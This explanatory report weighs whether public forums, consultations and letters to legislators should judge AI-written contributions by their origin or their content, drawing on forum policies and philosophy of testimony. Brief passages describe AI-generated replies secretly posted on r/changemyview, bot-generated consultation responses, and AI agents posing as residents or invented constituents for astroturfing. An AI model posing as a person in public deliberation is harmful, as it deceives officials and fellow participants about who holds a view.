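# Provenance versus content: how to judge AI-written contributions to public deliberation

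## What is being judged, and by which test

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who have something to settle together, such as whether a city should cap rents or how strictly a ministry should regulate vaping. It happens in online debate forums, in government consultations on new rules, and in letters to elected officials. A growing share of these contributions comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write and converse. Whoever runs a forum has to decide what to do with them.

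Some people think a forum should exclude machine-written text however good it is, while others think only the content of a contribution should count. Intermediate rules admit such text on conditions, usually that someone labels it as machine-written or that a person takes responsibility for it. The choice of rule can change which responses a government considers. The UK Department of Health and Social Care classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a consultation on smoking and vaping as fraudulent and bot-generated, and left them out of its analysis, as Bowthorpe (2026) reported in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*. Almost all of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes, and officials required to judge by content alone would have had to consider them.

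### Three kinds of forum

A deliberative forum is a place, online or official, where people exchange reasons on matters of common concern. This definition is close to the minimal consensus that Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, found among theorists of democracy, most of whom understand deliberation as a constructive and respectful exchange of reasons among equals. The paper adds four norms for judging such an exchange: civility, equality, rationality (people justify their claims and contest those of others) and reciprocity (people respond to one another).

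Online debate forums come closest to this ideal. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, a user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any comment that changed their view. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison praises the forum's highly developed rules for productive debate in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, which he wrote after news that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-generated replies there for four months. Even debate forums often fall short of the ideal, because many online comments never get a reply.

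In a government consultation, an agency publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment on it. Participants mainly address the officials who read the responses. They seldom answer each other, though in the United States they may, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* explains how to cite another person's comment before answering it. Officials have begun to use AI too. The UK government has described how an AI tool named Consult identified themes in more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation and sorted the responses into them, with Scottish Government experts checking the results by hand.

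Letters to legislators fit the definition only loosely, because the writers never see one another's letters, but they belong here because officials treat them as public opinion. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, elected officials have long relied on correspondence to learn what constituents want, especially informed voters who care about a particular issue. About half the emails to one British Labour MP's office now involve some form of AI, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026).

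### Degrees of machine involvement

"Some form of AI" covers many kinds of use. At one extreme, an AI agent runs an account by itself, choosing a thread and posting a comment that no person has read. Some people type a prompt and paste the result unchanged. Others write back and forth with a model, turning spoken notes into bullet points, then into an essay, then back into bullet points. Some have a model rewrite a finished draft, tidy a dictated transcript, or translate what they wrote in their own language. At the other extreme, a model only corrects spelling, or finds a statistic that the writer checks and reports in their own words.

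*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) divides the middle of this range into four stages. In the first, a person uses AI to brainstorm or outline and then writes the post alone. In the second, a model changes the form of a human draft. In the third, it also adds an idea that the person neither supplied nor verified. In the fourth, it expands a minimal instruction into a whole post. The autonomous account lies beyond the fourth stage.

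If a percentage replaces such stages, very different texts can get the same figure. *MixDetect* (2026), a method for scoring AI editing word by word, calculates the overall amount of editing as S = Q × M, where Q is scope (how much of the text the model changed) and M is intensity (how heavily it changed that part). If a model lightly smooths every sentence of one comment, Q = 1 and M = 0.2. If it replaces one sentence in five of another comment and leaves the rest alone, Q = 0.2 and M = 1. Both comments score 0.2, but in the second a replaced sentence may be the one that made the argument.

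AI editing also changes text in a different way from full generation, not just to a lesser degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones. Fully generated text showed a rise in both lexical diversity (roughly, the variety of words) and entropy (roughly, their unpredictability), whereas editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. Readers can also learn little from a text's wording about how much care went into it. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) points out that a passage can be AI-generated and still fully reviewed by a person, and concludes that no single scale captures the relevant distinctions.

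LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, defined "LLM output" in its March 2026 post *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The definition includes text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited, and text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. It excludes a person's writing that an LLM only lightly edited, and facts and arguments that a person found with an LLM's help and put into their own words. The moderators explain "substantially" only by saying "We'll know it when we see it."

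The first hard case, which came at once, was that of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who dictates rough drafts, gives the audio to Google's Gemini along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. The question was whether all of that needed a label. A moderator answered that transcription is different if the later editing is light, and drew the line between suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, bars AI-edited comments altogether. The moderator who posts as dang said the site values the spirit of its rules over their letter and deliberately keeps them imprecise. A user replied that the line is very hard to draw, and asked whether getting a synonym from an AI would count.

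In this report, "AI-written" means worded wholly or mostly by an LLM, whether or not a person posted it. "AI-assisted" means worded by a person who used an LLM for research, translation, feedback or light editing. These definitions are based on wording because most existing rules are. But a person can repeat an LLM's mistaken research in their own words, as a commenter objected when the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, announced its rules, and the result still counts as only AI-assisted. Any definition will also leave some unclear cases, such as a comment that is half reworded.

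### Provenance, content and disclosure

Under a provenance test, a forum admits or rejects a contribution based on who or what wrote it. For example, the Hacker News guidelines include the rule "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments."

Under a content test, a forum admits or rejects a contribution by what it says, whoever or whatever wrote it. An example is the rule "Remove any comment that gives no reason for its position." Pure content tests are rare in written policies on AI, since a forum that adopts one hardly needs such a policy. The essayist Gwern comes close in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, which proposes that a person must improve AI-written text until it is worth reading before posting it. The standard is quality, but the duty to improve applies only to AI-written text, so the rule still depends partly on provenance.

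Under a disclosure rule, a forum admits AI-written text if it is marked as such. Such a rule might read, "Label every passage that an LLM worded." LessWrong requires writers to put LLM output in visibly distinct blocks. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) describes software that places each post in one of four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act also requires clear labels on AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published on matters of public interest (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). The first draft of the accompanying code included a taxonomy to separate AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the drafters deleted it in the second draft (European Commission, March 2026, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking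 and Labelling*).

These tests describe how a forum decides, but not why. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI-generated content, and found that they worried about content quality, social dynamics and the burden of governing a community. A moderator who bans AI text because most of it is bad is using provenance as a proxy for quality, and that reason disappears once machines write well. The ban would still be justified if its purpose were to keep the forum a place for people to talk to each other.

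### Four things a contribution can do

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a contribution as one thing, when it can do at least four: offer reasons that others can check, give testimony, register one person's support, and engage another participant in exchange. Testimony here means a statement that the hearer accepts partly on the speaker's word and that the speaker can be held to account for. This four-part division is the report's own, but its parts are familiar. The NRC guide, for example, invites sound reasoning, personal experience, simple support or dissent, and replies to other comments.

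Take a proposed rule that would cap yearly rent increases, and an invented comment on it:

> My landlord raised my rent by 18% last year. The draft lets owners exceed the cap after a "substantial renovation" but never defines that term, so a coat of paint might qualify. I support the cap. The owner who commented above fears it will end repairs, but section 4 already lets owners add the cost of repairs to the rent.

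A tenant could have written these words, or an LLM could have produced them for an account with no tenant behind it.

The point about renovation holds whether a tenant or a machine makes it. An official can open the draft and see that the definition is missing and the loophole is real. The official can check what section 4 allows in the same way. Checking takes time, however, and a reader who cannot or will not look up a claim has to rely on the writer, so the reason begins to work as testimony.

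The sentence about the 18%, by contrast, is modest evidence when it comes from the tenant, who paid that rent, can produce the lease, and risks embarrassment or worse if the figure is false. The LLM had no lease and no increase to report, so even if some tenant in the city did face an 18% rise, the match would be accidental. A tenant who gives an LLM the facts, reads the result and stands by every word still vouches for the statement, but the LLM may add something the tenant never supplied. Joos and colleagues had models rewrite six real LinkedIn posts and asked 214 participants to rate the results without labels. Participants rated posts about a quarter of a point more trustworthy on a five-point scale when the prompt told the model to add an idea that the original lacked than when the model merely refined the post. Six posts are a small sample, but the result gives some reason to doubt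 that readers will notice an invention. Willison (2026) draws his personal line here. He writes any text on his blog that expresses opinions or uses "I" himself, and he uses LLMs for proofreading.

The message "I support the cap" counts as one person's support if a real person stands behind it and the same person isn't behind five hundred others. Who wrote the words hardly matters, because someone who signs a tenants' union's form letter, or asks an LLM for a draft and sends it, still supports the cap. How much such support should weigh depends on the forum. According to the NRC's guide for commenters, the process "is not a vote" and one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters, though public support may help guide policy. A legislator reading mail has more reason than the NRC to count supporters.

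The last sentence is a reply to the owner. The owner can read section 4 and drop the objection, no matter who pointed to it. But if the owner writes back that section 4 excludes roofs, the tenant may concede or propose an amendment that both could accept, and the two will go on living under the rule they argued about. An AI agent may also write back, perhaps with a better answer than the tenant's, but then no resident has heard the owner out. Some people think this defeats half the purpose of a forum, while others see no loss if the argument improved. We cannot settle that disagreement by examining the comment's wording.

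People who seem to contradict each other are often thinking of different sentences in the same comment. In the discussion under Tremlett and Francis's announcement, Dawn Drescher cared whether a post's ideas were good and found it "irrelevant" who typed it. Nick Laing wanted the words under a person's name to be entirely their own, and said that the quality of ideas and reasoning was only half of what mattered. Drescher's position fits the sentence about renovation, and Laing's fits the reply to the owner.

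### Where the positions part

Sorting the sentences leaves open whether authorship matters when the argument is good. The renovation example suggests that it does not, but in that case an official could check the argument just by consulting a document. Most arguments about public policy are harder to verify, and readers may accept a poor one because a skilled writer, human or machine, has made it attractive.

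When officials count letters to gauge public opinion, they need in principle to know only that each letter has its own sender, not who wrote it. They have often inferred that the senders were different from the variety of the letters, but the Brennan Center warns that generative AI can now produce unique letters from invented constituents on a massive scale. Such letters can be used for astroturfing, which makes a campaign run by a few people look like the independent opinion of many.

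A further question is how AI participation affects a discussion over time, since people who suspect that the other party is a machine may stop writing or stop answering one another. Nobody can settle that by inspecting one comment. Another question is whether authorship can be known at all. The tenant's comment and the LLM's are identical, so only evidence from outside the text could distinguish them.

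## The case for excluding machine-written text whatever its quality

If the tenant and the LLM post the same good comment on the rent cap, word for word, a forum that keeps the tenant's copy and removes the machine's needs a reason that doesn't depend on the words. People who favour such a rule have offered at least four. A machine cannot vouch for what it writes. It will not have to live with what the discussion decides. Some places exist so that people can talk to people. And since writing now takes little effort but reading still takes time, readers want some evidence of effort before they read a comment.

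Complaints about quality no longer apply once machines write well. A useful test of each argument for exclusion is therefore how much of it would still hold for an imaginary LLM whose comments are always accurate, relevant and as well written as anything a person could produce.

### Testimony and accountability

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, begins with an objection to his own view. Two people follow different trains of thought and happen to publish identical texts. The reader sees only the text, so how could the thinking behind it make any difference? On this view text "screens off" thought. The phrase comes from probability theory, where one fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second tells you nothing more. If C is a claim that appears in a text T, and O is the text's origin, the view amounts to

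P(C | T, O) = P(C | T)

Benson-Tilsen thinks that how we should interpret a text depends on the process that produced it. The rent comment's claim about the 18% increase supports his view. A tenant's word is some evidence for the claim and an LLM's is almost none, so a reader who learns the comment's origin should revise their estimate of how likely it is to be true. For the claim that the draft doesn't define "substantial renovation", the author stops mattering once an official has checked the draft, but the text alone would not make the author irrelevant.

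A commenter under the essay made a similar point with two imagined posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and anyone with a computer can verify it. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses from interviews in nursing homes. If an LLM wrote both, the number would keep its value but the interviews would be worthless, whether or not readers could have told the difference.

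Benson-Tilsen also argues that people who assert something in public imply that their words mean roughly what the hearer takes them to mean and that the claim reflects their actual view. They also imply that they reached it by a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and that they will continue that process if the hearer wants to pursue the matter. Hearers keep track of who is reliable about what, such as mathematics or handling emotions, and because they are always short of time, they rely on that record instead of checking. Someone who turns out to be wrong can admit the mistake and accept the loss of credibility. In Benson-Tilsen's view, they cannot fairly say afterwards that the post was only LLM output and should not count against them.

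Follow-up questions also matter because they let hearers trace a claim to its source. In his example, David thinks a group should ostracise Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on what Eve told them, David has one witness, not the two he thought he had, and he can find this out only by asking. LLM text blends claims from many places without naming them, so it can look like a consensus when nobody in particular has seen anything. A Hacker News user, grayclhn, described an everyday version of this problem in a mid-2026 thread where dang, the site's moderator, was discussing AI text. After reviewing hundreds of AI-written documents at work, grayclhn could no longer tell whether a gap in one meant that the author had misunderstood the subject or had understood it but not proofread the machine's text.

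Part of the essay's argument depends on the judgement that the LLMs of 2025 have no mind behind their text that could investigate, notice a contradiction and correct itself. Commenters disputed this, one of them citing GPT-5 correcting its own work mid-task. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant investigation that produces new concepts. He also offers a stronger version of the argument without this premise, which is that even if LLMs are minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

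Most philosophers of testimony would go further and say that a machine cannot testify on its own account either. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces their view to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone others can trust. On responsibility, Sanford Goldberg says that if a computer gives a false answer, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. On trust, Annette Baier held that people can betray us but an artefact can only disappoint us. Intention is the least settled of the three. Jennifer Lackey allows that a speaker may testify without meaning to, provided that hearers reasonably take the utterance as conveying the information. That would seem to include chatbots, but she still reserves testimony for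 persons.

Jürgen Habermas's account of sincerity in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) explains why later conduct matters so much here. A speaker who wants to reach an understanding with someone claims that the statement is true, that it is appropriate to make, and that they mean it. The speaker can defend the first two claims with further reasons, but can show sincerity only by acting afterwards as the words imply. A tenant who writes "I support the cap" can turn up to the hearing, or can cast doubt on their sincerity by lobbying against the cap. If nobody stands behind an LLM's comment, no such conduct can follow, however convincing the comment is.

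Even if machine-written text were perfect, the case for excluding it would hold in full for first-person statements, because better prose cannot make an invented rent increase real. For impersonal facts, much of the case would no longer apply. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a passenger who finds out that the voice is automated still has good grounds to believe it. A sufficiently reliable LLM would be in the same position. Freiman proposes a category for such cases, "AI-testimony". It would cover output that states propositions, that a system generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that strikes people as similar to a human's. A forum could use this category to admit machine output as information without counting the machine as a speaker.

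The best reply to the testimony argument is that people often fail its standard themselves. They repeat talking points they have never examined, post under throwaway names, and don't return to answer questions. A person who reads an LLM's draft, checks it, and answers for it meets the standard well enough. Another Hacker News user made this point to grayclhn, arguing that whoever posts a piece is responsible for it and that the fault lies with people who decline the responsibility. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay noted that nearly the same complaint applies to human ghostwriters, who never caused much trouble because they cost more than LLM text.

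Benson-Tilsen answers this with a dilemma. If the LLM's text contains something surprising, you should not post it without investigating it, and once you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. If it contains nothing surprising, there is no reason to post it. The claim that you could write something better is the weak step. It is doubtful for someone writing in a second language, and it would be false for everybody if the LLM were perfect. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. So the argument separates contributions that someone answers for from those that nobody answers for, which is not the same as separating human wording from machine wording. It also doesn't apply to arguments that readers can check for themselves.

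Freiman also draws a historical warning from Steven Shapin's study of seventeenth-century English science, where a gentleman's word counted because his wealth was supposed to free him from the pressures that might make a merchant or a labourer lie. Deciding in advance what kind of speaker can testify saves time, but it can shut out people who know something.

### People who must live with the outcome

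Friess and colleagues include reciprocity in their list of deliberative norms, meaning that people respond to one another. An LLM can do that, and more patiently than most people. Political theorists have usually meant more by the word. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Joshua Cohen holds that a decision is legitimate if equals could freely reach a reasoned agreement on it, and that those who deliberate accept the result as binding on themselves. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that because citizens impose laws on one another, each owes the others reasons they could accept and may expect the same in return. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young makes a decision's legitimacy depend on whether the people it affects had a part in making it.

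None of the three was writing about LLMs, but an argument for exclusion follows fairly directly. When the tenant proposes a rent cap with an exemption for roof repairs, both the tenant and the owner will have to live under those terms. The tenant therefore has a reason to propose something tolerable, and the owner has a reason to treat the proposal as an offer. If the tenant concedes a point, they give something up. An AI agent can produce the same proposal and the same concession, but it gives nothing up by conceding because it neither rents nor owns the building, and someone may set another copy of it to argue the reverse tomorrow.

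This argument does not mention quality, so perfect text leaves it untouched. Whether it justifies removing the text is another matter.

The argument that machines should be excluded because they don't live under the decisions being debated has two weaknesses. First, forums already listen to outsiders. An economist from another country may write to a city about what happened when her own city capped rents, and nobody objects that the cap will not apply to her. The city hears her as a witness without a vote, and it could hear a machine in the same way. Second, a tenant who asks an LLM to word a letter is still a tenant, so the argument applies to autonomous agents and invented residents but has little force against residents who get help.

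The argument also assumes that participants are making a decision together. Users of r/changemyview argue about whatever someone posts, and the thread produces no rule that they must live under, so they owe one another less than Gutmann and Thompson's citizens do. The argument is strongest in a citizens' assembly or a neighbourhood consultation, where the participants are settling terms among themselves.

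Young complained that theorists of deliberation favoured calm, orderly, articulate speech, and so favoured people whose schooling had taught them to speak that way. She wanted room for storytelling, and for greeting, in which participants acknowledge each other before they begin to argue. An LLM can help someone whom officials would otherwise ignore to write in the register they respect. It can also flatten that person's story into the same register, whose dominance Young disliked. A blanket ban on AI wording would prevent both the help and the flattening.

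People break reciprocity too. A lobbyist may not intend to accept any answer, and a troll may want only to annoy. Defenders of the reciprocity argument usually reply that the troll is still a member, whom others can reproach for breaking terms that apply to everyone. That difference is real but modest in practice, because forums remove trolls for bad behaviour and could do the same to badly behaved agents. The argument does show that an AI agent has no standing as a party to the decision. A forum may therefore refuse it a seat, a turn to speak or a place in the count, and may object strongly when it poses as a resident. But the forum would need a further reason to delete a sound argument because no resident wrote it.

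### A place for people

A chess club may bar computers from its tournaments even though they play far better than any member, because the club exists so that its members can play one another. A discussion forum can exclude machine-written text for the same reason, however good the text is. Hacker News is the clearest example.

In 2025 dang wrote that Hacker News had never allowed generated comments or bots, apart from one official account, even long before ChatGPT. He was reluctant to add a formal rule because it arguably followed from the existing guidelines, the matter was changing fast, and users were coping. That December a user asked, in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*, whether the guidelines should cover people who paste in a chatbot's answer, explaining that they came to the site for human conversation. Hacker News added the rule on 11 March 2026 (AIToolly,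 2026). The guideline bans generated and AI-edited comments because "HN is for conversation between humans." The user usefulposter submitted the new wording as a post, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, which had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments within about a day.

The stated reason for the rule is that the site is for conversation between people. Under the same guidelines, users should have an identity that others can relate to, but they may use throwaway accounts for sensitive information, so they don't have to stake a lasting reputation. In mid-2026 dang called conversation on the site "a social activity for humans" and added that the moderators themselves rely heavily on LLMs, so the rule is not a sign of hostility to the technology.

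One critic argues in *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* that the rule commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an argument by its source. This would be right if the moderators inferred from a comment's origin that it was false or badly reasoned, but they need not infer either to exclude it, just as a chess club can turn away a computer without disputing its moves. The charge does apply to a user who answers a good point with "an AI wrote that" and thinks the point refuted.

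The ban on AI editing is harder to defend than the ban on generated comments, because an edited comment does have a person behind it. dang defended it as a way to protect users. He had seen people abused for using ChatGPT just to correct their English, and he did not want nervous non-native speakers or disabled users to suffer for trying to improve their comments. He had written in 2025 that the site was better off with what such people originally wrote, because readers wanted to hear them "in their own voice". Critics replied that AI editing is especially valuable to these users. One critic, BeetleB, who used an LLM mainly to catch typos, pointed out that moderators never notice the harmless cases and so form their opinion from the bad ones. dang's reason also depends on other users' hostility, so it would disappear if readers stopped minding AI editing or could no longer detect it. The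 reason for banning generated comments would remain.

An exchange in dang's thread of mid-2026 shows what the ban on generated comments is meant to protect. A user had objected that readers should consider an argument's premises and form instead of its author. Grayclhn looked up this person's background, wrote a patient reply that tried to find common ground, and then decided that the objection was "clearly ai-written" and the reply a waste of time. Grayclhn had stopped believing that there was a person to be patient with, and even a perfect LLM would not put one there. The argument from purpose therefore holds even if the text is perfect. But the other user answered that the comment was not AI-written. If that is true, as it may well be, the suspicion spoiled the kind of exchange that the rule is meant to protect.

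Wikipedia has a similar rule for its discussion pages, where volunteer editors debate articles and settle disputes. A site-wide discussion in December 2024, listed on Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence* page, concluded that administrators and the editors who close discussions may discount, strike or collapse obvious uses of generative LLMs. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) quotes the resulting guideline, which covers comments, nominations and opening statements that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by an LLM. Editors may also close a topic if its author will not set out the ideas personally, and they reopen it once the author does.

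The reasoning appears in Wikipedia's *Large language models*, an information page without the force of policy. The June 2026 version presumes that editors can come up with their own ideas, and says that comments which "do not represent an actual person's thoughts" are not useful in discussions. Repeated misuse can lead to a block. Non-native speakers may use an LLM to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words, though the page recommends ordinary grammar checkers and translation tools instead. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* summarises these rules as a ban on generative AI on the English Wikipedia's talk pages, but the guideline is milder. It permits removal without requiring it, and it covers only obvious cases. It would therefore not cover comments from an LLM that wrote like a person, even though they still wouldn't represent a person's thoughts.

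The argument from purpose is the most secure of the four, but also the narrowest. It applies to forums that may choose who takes part. A ministry consulting the public about vaping does not have that freedom. It consults to find out what people think and what it has overlooked, so a preference for hearing from humans does not justify ignoring a correct observation about the draft. Even among private forums, a community that would like to argue with machines has equally good grounds for doing so. A human-only rule also does not produce good conversation by itself, since people post thoughtless comments without AI. Hacker News has separate rules against shallow dismissals and generic tangents, and it needed them before LLMs existed.

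### Effort as a screen

A long, orderly comment used to be some evidence that its author had something to say, because people with nothing to say seldom spend an hour writing. Gwern's principle is that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. He describes a comment as a gift from both the author and the readers, who give their time on the assumption that the author tried. Readers who receive only a chatbot's unedited answer could have asked the chatbot themselves.

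Suppose a forum receives 150 comments, 100 of them good. Each takes a minute to read, and a good one gives the reader a benefit worth five minutes, so reading is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of the comments are good. A comment picked at random is worth 100/150 × 5, or about 3.3 minutes, on average. If LLMs then add 850 poor comments, the average falls to 100/1,000 × 5, or half a minute, and a sensible reader gives up. The 100 good comments lose their audience although they haven't changed. If moderators can easily remove the AI-written comments, the average returns to 3.3 minutes, and nobody has to read all 1,000 to find the bad ones. The moderators are using authorship as a proxy for effort, and so for quality.

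Wikipedia applies this reasoning to its articles. It describes an informal social contract under which editors put real work into their contributions so that other volunteers don't have to clean up after them. It now bars editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite article text, except for basic copyediting and translation. The rule shifts the work of checking from the reader to the contributor. Editors who are reasonably certain that an LLM wrote a passage can act without identifying a specific error, and whoever wants to keep the passage must show that it complies with policy.

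Thoughtless human comments are a weaker objection here than they were to the testimony argument, because careless people mostly write short things. A lazy joke takes five seconds to type and two to read, so the writer's effort stays roughly in proportion to the reader's, whereas one line of instruction to an LLM can produce a thousand words. A better reply is that effort was always a poor guide to value. An expert's one-line correction may be worth more than a crank's ten pages, and some people work hard on AI-written text. In dang's mid-2026 thread, the user heurist argued that critics ignore the human side of the process, because the result moves a long way from the model's first output once a person starts adding ideas. A test of authorship doesn't distinguish that person from someone who pasted the first answer. It also works only as well as moderators can recognise AI text, which dang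 admits is impossible to do for certain.

This argument loses almost all its force if AI text is always good. If the 850 extra comments are all good, 95% of the total is worth reading, the average return rises to 4.75 minutes, and a ban removes most of the comments worth reading. There would still be too many for anyone to read, but a forum can rank comments or limit how many each account may post, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Even when AI text is imperfect, the argument weakens as the share of good AI text rises, and it strengthens wherever people carelessly post text that took little effort to produce.

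*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these reasons communities give on Reddit, where each community, or subreddit, writes its own rules. The researchers collected the published rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Two of them labelled samples by hand and refined their instructions to an LLM until its labels agreed closely with theirs (a reliability score of 0.95). The LLM then labelled the rest. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections, the number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 (0.6%) to 2,808 (1.2%). Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

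The November 2024 collection contained 4,458 rules on AI. Of these, 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions, and 18% required disclosure. The most common reasons were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Accuracy came up in under 1% of rules, as did the objection that the content was not human. About forty rules made that objection, including one from a community that believes hip hop is made by humans. Even if no rule gave more than one reason, the reasons that Lloyd and colleagues list would cover only about 57% of the rules, so more than two in five give no explanation. Rules that mentioned authenticity more often referred to the content, such as a doctored photograph, than to the interaction.

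On this evidence, subreddits that explain their AI rules mainly cite quality and effort, and better models would undermine those reasons. But the study is only a rough guide to deliberative forums, because most of the rules concerned images or art, and fewer than 7% mentioned text. Communities about politics made up 0.5% of the subreddits with AI rules and 2.2% of those with other rules only. Lloyd and colleagues also caution that moderators tend to write a rule after an incident, so a community without an AI rule may still care a great deal about human company. They found fewer AI rules in social support communities, and suggest that members there may already agree on the issue. They expect some existing rules to disappear if AI use becomes ordinary.

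## The case for judging only the content

Moderators who ban AI text because most of it is poor are using its origin as a proxy for quality. People who favour a content test argue that forums should instead judge quality directly, by reading each comment and keeping the good ones.

### Arguments and their origins

*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* says that "Ideas matter more than authorship" and then accuses Hacker News of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, and the daydream isn't evidence for or against it. Similarly, whether the conclusion of an argument about rent follows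 from its premises doesn't depend on who wrote the argument.

Judging a claim by its source is not a fallacy when the claim rests on someone's word. *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in Fallacy Files, an online guide to bad reasoning, distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's argument may be valid even though their testimony deserves little credit. The sentence about the 18% increase is testimony, so asking who wrote it is ordinary caution.

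Origins can also affect how much evidence there is for a claim. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* discusses arguments that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. Suppose forty tenants who have never met each tell the city that the same landlord bills them for repairs he never makes. The simplest explanation is that he does. If the city then learns that one person had an LLM write all forty reports, the reports are hardly any evidence against the landlord, because there is now another explanation for why they agree.

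Where something comes from can also be a reason to trust it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A player who cannot search all the possible continuations accepts Deep Blue's move because of how the program finds its moves.

In all these cases, the source matters to the extent that readers leave something unchecked. Suppose one source gets 95% of its claims right and another gets 60% right. A reader who checks nothing should trust the first far more. If the reader instead uses a check that passes every true claim and catches nine in ten false ones, the chance that a passing claim is true is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or about 99.5%, for the better source and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.1), or about 94%, for the worse one. The check shrinks the gap from 35 points to about six, and a check that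 caught every false claim would eliminate it.

Benson-Tilsen denied that a text screens off the thinking behind it. A defender of the content test can agree, and rely on the check instead. If K is the fact that a claim C has passed a complete check, and O is again the text's origin, then

P(C | K, O) = P(C | K)

Mathematicians came very close to having such a check in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing a theorem and every step of its proof as code that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote it, and rejects the proof if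 any step fails.

The proof looked bad by the signs readers normally use to judge an author. Aaronson's wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. Apparently no human had yet understood it. None of this counted against the theorem, because every step had passed verification. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts how, the following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second without sleeping would take about 200 days.

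People don't need to know who wrote a proof that has been checked in Lean. They still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about, but they can do that by reading a few definitions, and knowing who the author is doesn't help.

Even here, people want more than a verdict. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson explains why he accepted an AI proof before he understood it. The proof was of a conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis. He had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over the proof and understood it. In 2019, he had written about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. From the certificate alone, he would have known that the conjecture was true, but not why. Moshkovitz spent weeks studying the Unique Games proof with colleagues and an OpenAI model, and then needed three hours to lecture on part of it.

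Public deliberation has no kernel to check every step of an argument. The point about renovation comes closest to being fully checkable. The claim that rent caps discourage building is harder to check because it depends on studies from other cities, on whether this city resembles them, and on a forecast. Someone who accepts all of that must still decide how to weigh present tenants against future ones. Readers check part of such an argument and trust the rest, with no guarantee that a persuasive comment is accurate. A comment can also mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out contrary studies. The genetic fallacy is a good reason not to dismiss a machine's argument after examining it, but it gives much less guidance on how far to trust the parts that nobody has examined.

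### What the listener stands to lose

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms the people who disagree with it even more than the people who hold it. If the opinion is right, its opponents lose the chance to correct their error, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it collide with error. Because this harm falls on the listeners, it does not depend on whether the speaker had a right to speak or even had a mind.

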